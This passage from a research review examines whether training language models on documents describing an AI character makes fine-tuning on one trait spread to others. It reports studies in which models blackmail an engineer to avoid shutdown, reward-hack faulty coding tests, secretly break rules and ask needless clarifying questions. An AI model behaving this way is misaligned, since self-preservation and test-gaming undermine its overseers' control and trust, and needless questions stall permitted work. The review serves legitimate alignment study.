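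Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope for the spread of unsafe advice fell as they fine-tuned deeper layers. In OLMo 3, for medicine and extreme sports, it was 1.15 for the first three layers and .69 for the last three. When they instead added a vector to Qwen2.5-14B, they found no such decline, and adding it at middle layers produced the most unsafe advice. The results may differ because the vectors came from averaged activity rather than training. Still, a vector that brings out a behavior doesn't necessarily spread it the same way fine-tuning does.

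### Predictions for a dissimilar behavior

Without the documents, neither explanation predicts that training on flattery will bring out the tea habit. With the documents, the character explanation predicts that it will, if flattery is strong enough evidence for Marlo. The overlap explanation predicts that the documents will make no difference if overlap comes only from pretraining.

Hahm and colleagues' results contradict that form of the overlap explanation. Owls and acacias became linked only after document training, and removing the measured overlap between their vectors did not break the link.

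But document training could create new connections inside the model, just as the texts about invented creatures did. A thousand documents that mention owls and acacias together might connect the two preferences directly, whether or not the model represents anyone who has both. This version, which can be called learned association, also predicts the tea habit. It differs from the character explanation in other situations:

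| Experiment | Character explanation | Learned association |
|---|---|---|
| The documents attribute flattery and the tea to Marlo | Tea habit appears if flattery points to Marlo | Tea habit appears |
| The documents mention both habits together but attribute the tea to someone else | Little or no tea habit | Tea habit appears about as often |
| The training prompts ask for flattery | Little tea habit | Tea habit declines only as much as flattery does |
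| The developer trains the tea habit and tests for flattery | More spread than in the other direction, because the tea identifies Marlo better | Similar spread in both directions if both habits are equally easy to bring out |

Hahm and colleagues' experiments with chains of documents don't show whether the model reaches its answer by association or by inferring Acaciawl. Association could lead it from owls to acacias to the city of Gumi. The documents don't name Acaciawl's favorite city, but they do say that acacia lovers favor Gumi, so a model that had inferred Acaciawl could also answer Gumi.

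The explanations may also differ less than their supporters suggest. *Story Imprinting* describes the transfer of quirks from story characters to the Assistant as "a form of pattern matching over latent states". On this view, a character could be just a set of features that tend to be active together, and the model would not need to infer Marlo's identity in any richer sense. It would still matter whether the model keeps track of which habits belong to whom.

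The second row of the table describes a test of this. An experimenter could write documents about two invented assistants who work together. Marlo flatters people, and Tilda recommends the tea. Each document would mention both habits as often and as close together as the original documents do. The experimenter would first check that the model can say which assistant has which habit, because a model that confuses them would show the tea habit under either explanation. After fine-tuning on flattery, a high rate of tea recommendations would favor association. A rate near zero, if the original documents produce a high one, would mean that the habits have to belong to the same character for the spread to occur.

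## Document training in near-production models

A company that trains a model on documents about the model's character normally does so before most of its training as an assistant. Researchers call this stage "midtraining" because it comes between pretraining and post-training. A habit described in the documents then has to last through much more training than the thousand or so fine-tuning examples that Hahm and colleagues used. It also has to appear in long conversations and complicated tasks, not just in answers to direct questions.

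### Documents about AI in general

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how the training text described AI. Each of their 4,174 test questions describes a situation and offers an AI two actions. One action is aligned, meaning that it respects the developers' intentions, and the other is misaligned, such as secretly designing a successor to share the AI's own goals.

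For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents each, including news articles, lecture transcripts and plot summaries, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Either set made up about 1 percent of a model's training text. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on these questions when given a prompt stating that they were an AI.

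| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Web text and documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 27% |
| Web text and documents about aligned AI | 9% | 12% |

Training on documents about aligned AI had a large effect, most of which survived post-training on about two million conversations. The effect also extended to the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook and were not covered by any of the documents. On these questions, the rate measured before post-training fell from 40 to 6 percent.

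The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent, close to the starting rate of 45 percent. The model trained on ordinary web text was also the most inclined to choose by position. It may have had no clear preference between many of the actions, in which case the documents gave it a preference more than they reversed one.

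Hahm and colleagues' documents had almost no effect by themselves, perhaps because the characters in them are unlike an ordinary assistant. The documents about aligned AI, by contrast, describe AI systems in general, and the test prompts tell the model that it is an AI system.

Misaligned choices rose slightly after post-training, from 9 to 12 percent, even though post-training included some good behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. If the documents had tied all of an aligned AI's behaviors together, training on refusals might have brought out more of the others. But the rate was already low, which left little room for improvement, and Tice and colleagues note that the post-training examples dealt mainly with misuse by people, while the documents dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI.

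After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI made bad choices less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. But when they added these documents only near the end of pretraining, the model remained worse after post-training, making bad choices about 47 percent of the time.

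The benefits of the aligned documents were also fairly narrow. Scores for general personality traits such as extraversion hardly changed. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice still produced emergent misalignment, whichever documents a model had trained on. Fiction was much less effective than the targeted documents. In one version, the researchers rewrote public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. They suspect that the targeted documents did better partly because they resembled the test questions.

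### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a follow-up experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model released in 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. This stage left out safety training so that the effects of safety training would not be confused with those of the documents.

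The tests ranged from close to the documents to far from them:

- On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook questions.
- On five of seven chat tests, the two sets of documents led to similar scores. Aligned documents led to better behavior in a blackmail scenario, but misaligned documents led to better behavior on a benchmark of concern for people's well-being.
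- On agent tests, such as whether a model secretly breaks rules or cheats on impossible coding problems, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

Both document-trained copies did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. But the third copy had no extra documents, so some of this advantage could come from additional training on any text. Comparing the two document-trained copies with each other avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that the documents' content stopped mattering in distant tests.

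OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. They used one kind of document, and using more documents or training on them earlier might have worked better. The researchers also did not check whether the documents made the model better at recognizing when it was being tested, which could raise its scores without improving its behavior elsewhere.

"Distance" is also a loose description here. The agent tests are longer than the multiple-choice questions, involve different situations and require the model to act instead of choosing between two written options. Any of these differences could have made the effect fade. Li and colleagues calculated distance from a model's internal activity, and a similar measurement would help separate these explanations.

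A more important limitation for the question about Marlo is that the later training did not target any behavior described in the documents. Solving mathematics problems reveals little about whether an AI is honest. The trial therefore tests whether the documents' effect survives unrelated training, not whether fine-tuning on one described behavior brings out another.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

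In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on only part of what their training documents described. The documents described the Charter, an invented set of rules that AI dispatchers follow when assigning crews to trading voyages. The models had up to 110 billion parameters and trained on up to a billion tokens of these documents. After general training in following instructions, the researchers fine-tuned the models on assignments that required five of the Charter's seven clauses, then tested the other two. Control models received the same fine-tuning but trained on unrelated documents.

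| Model | Followed the two untrained clauses, unrelated documents | Followed them, Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

All of these models learned the five trained clauses. The documents clearly helped with the other two, but the gains of 34 and 11 points are modest compared with most of the gains Hahm and colleagues found, which ranged from 23 to 93 points. This may be partly because the Charter's clauses are harder to carry out. A model only has to produce a word from the documents to name the acacia as its favorite tree, but following the Charter requires it to compare several crews, for instance by working out which has waited longest.

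Some of the gain also came from worked examples in the documents, in which dispatchers applied the two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these examples with general descriptions of the same total length, the gains shrank in both models. Every model in the comparison had received the fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how much the documents would have achieved without it.

In a second setting, the documents described "Python 4", a made-up version of the Python programming language with eight unusual rules. The researchers fine-tuned models on programs that used four of these rules. To their surprise, the models then followed the other four less often than before fine-tuning. Seeing many Python 4 programs that didn't use those four rules may have taught the models not to follow them.

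A small amount of contrary evidence had a large effect in the shipping task too. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples fit two motives equally well, because the crew that the Charter favored was also the cheapest. When the two motives conflicted, a model trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90 percent of the time. That rate fell to 13 percent when the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) so that the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew instead of the one the Charter favored.

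Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect of documents is brittle. A Bayesian learner would also behave roughly this way. The other 98 percent of the examples don't indicate which motive is correct, so the 164 informative ones are the only direct evidence of how this dispatcher behaves. Either way, a developer can't rely on documents to determine a model's motives if even a small part of the later training data supports a different motive.

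### Knowing about a trait without showing it

The model that had switched to the cheapest crews still endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before. Another experiment used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples. In that experiment, a model trained on the Charter documents often considered the Charter in its written reasoning, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

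Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw a similar gap between knowledge and behavior in Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They wrote a list of desirable traits and trained the model on documents such as forum threads, emails and research papers in which Gemini has them. They then added chat examples in which the assistant shows the traits. To measure knowledge, they asked open questions about important values and counted how many answers matched the list. Early versions of the model improved on this test before they reliably showed the traits in conversations.

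The team tested behavior in situations unlike the chat examples. In one, the model acted as a therapist while a second model played a client with escalating delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to get the tested model to violate a trait. Chat fine-tuning improved results somewhat on every test, and document training improved them on most, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning.

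Getting document training to work took many weeks. Early attempts often damaged the model's abilities, which could look like good behavior because a model that can no longer use software tools can't misuse them either. The team thinks starting from a version of the model without post-training helped, but they did not test most of their changes separately.

Their most useful result for predicting side effects came from a mistake. To teach "appropriate agency", they generated conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". They suggest that when a dataset contains too many examples of the form "if X then Y", a model can reduce its training loss by learning "always do Y".

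The bias toward "true" in Misra and colleagues' models probably had a similar cause. An experimenter who sees a habit in an unexpected place might therefore mistake the effect of a poorly balanced dataset for the influence of the documents.

To find such patterns before training, the team had a model scan batches of examples for recurring features, then counted each feature across the dataset. In one dataset, many responses began by validating the user's emotions, and the team suspected that this encouraged the trained model to accept delusions. After they removed those examples and retrained, the share of the model's responses that began this way fell from 26 to 20 percent, but it accepted delusions about as often as before. The model had picked up the habit from the examples, but the habit did not explain why it accepted delusions.

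These trials don't reveal whether fine-tuning on some of the traits would bring out the rest, because the chat examples covered the whole list.

### What training data carries over

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has made the strongest claims for training on documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they use documents partly because they hope that, once a model has a detailed picture of Claude's character, fine-tuning it on some of the traits will bring out all of them. This is the effect a developer would look for with Marlo, applied to good behavior.

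The main tests put the model in a fictional situation where misconduct would help it reach its goal. For example, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before training on documents, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations.

| Situation in the training examples | Responses | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
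| The AI faces a dilemma much like the tests | Avoids the misconduct | 15% |
| The AI faces a dilemma much like the tests | Avoids it and usually reasons about its values | 3% |
| A user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma | Before a final rewrite | 19% |
| A user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma | After a final rewrite | About 1% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. The content of the responses mattered far more here than whether the situations resembled the tests. Training on ten thousand close imitations of the tests did little to reduce the misconduct when the responses merely avoided it, while a much smaller set of advice conversations nearly eliminated it.

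This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that dispositions spread most to prompts like the training prompts. But they mostly compared test prompts for the same fine-tuned model, whereas Kutasov and colleagues compared different training responses. A response that explains why blackmail is wrong has something in common with good behavior in many other situations, while one that ignores the opportunity for blackmail may teach little beyond what to do in that kind of story.

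The training situations did matter for tests that differed more from the original ones. In a broader automated audit, training on the advice conversations improved behavior generally, while training on close imitations of the original tests did not. A developer who checked only the original tests could have concluded that both methods had fixed the problem.

The documents had a substantial effect of their own. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, and then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents were not designed around blackmail. Stories about an AI handling everyday difficulties, such as setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism, contributed to the drop. The success of fiction here contrasts with Tice and colleagues' results, but Kutasov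 and colleagues used more capable models, and many of their stories explained the character's reasoning.

The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, which did not specifically reinforce what the documents had taught. This difference in rewards, along with differences in the documents and models, may explain much of why the results differed.

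Kutasov and colleagues also tried documents claiming explicitly that AIs that follow the constitution in one respect follow it in others. These are similar to the documents Hahm and colleagues used to pair owls with acacias. Kutasov's documents were less effective than varied texts that resembled ordinary web pages or discussed the constitution openly. However, the researchers judged the documents by the models' knowledge of the constitution and overall misalignment. They did not report fine-tuning one trait and measuring each of the others, so their hope of eliciting the whole character remains largely untested.

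The model seems not to have fully applied the description to itself. It gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", even after training on examples consistent with the constitution. In one of the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is a mild version of the problem that Berglund and colleagues illustrated with the amnesiac Brad Pitt.

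### New links and old ones

Documents might also prevent a disposition from spreading. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes become misaligned more broadly. An inoculation prompt that presents reward hacking as acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny (2026) asked in *Shallow Beliefs* whether documents containing the same message could replace the prompt.

Researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents claiming that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model accepted the claim by every measure they used. It defended the claim in debates and judged its own reward hacking more favorably. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating.

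The documents increased misalignment in the models that learned to cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, these models had misalignment scores between .25 and .36 without the documents and between .37 and .55 with them. The inoculation prompt, by contrast, kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people or systems that judge actions by their consequences. The documents alone and reward hacking alone each made little difference to how often the model appealed to consequences when answering ethical questions, but the two together raised the rate substantially. Hahm and colleagues found the same pattern across four conditions for owls and acacias, using a smaller model and fine-tuning on written examples instead of reinforcement learning.

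Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one. Pretraining already links reward hacking with bad behavior, but does not strongly link it with this style of moral reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues' results with invented creatures fit this explanation, since models learned a second set of pairs less well if they had already learned a conflicting one.

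The documents may have backfired because of learned association. Even a text written to argue that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior mentions reward hacking and misalignment together, which might strengthen the link it is meant to break. Jose and Stastny also suspect the link grew stronger, but they did not examine the model's internal activity to check. They tested one model on one set of coding problems, and their document training used LoRA and far less text than a company might use. A larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked.

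Later training can also directly contradict a description. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that some traits survive reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite, although the model still learns the rewarded behavior.

### Why the small experiments look more successful

Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial trained after the documents.

| Trial | Described behaviors that later training targeted |
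|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | One of each character's two behaviors |
| OpenAI | None |
| Baines and colleagues | Five of the Charter's seven clauses |
| Google DeepMind | All of the listed traits |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Harmless behavior in general |
| Jose and Stastny, second experiment | Reward hacking, but not the moral reasoning |

Only the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, Baines and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny clearly separate a trained behavior from an untrained one. All three found some spread. OpenAI's negative result doesn't contradict them, because its experiment didn't clearly make that separation. But none of the three included the full post-training of a commercial assistant between training on the documents and the final test. Jose and Stastny started from a model that had already been post-trained, and Baines and colleagues used a deliberately short version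 of post-training.

In realistic tests, more things also influence the model's behavior. When a user asks for its favorite tree, little besides an association with acacias affects the answer. In an agent task, the context includes instructions, tools, a goal and perhaps hundreds of earlier steps, and each can change what the model does. A model that shows a disposition in 90 percent of its answers to direct questions may therefore show it much less often in ordinary use.

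These results suggest that Marlo's habits would fail for different reasons. Hiding bad news conflicts with the honesty that post-training usually rewards, so the documents would have to overcome an existing disposition. The tea habit is a new association with little opposing it, and it might survive long training on mathematics and code. But showing the assistant recommending other brands in 2 percent of later conversations could be enough to remove the habit, even if the model could still say which tea Marlo prefers.
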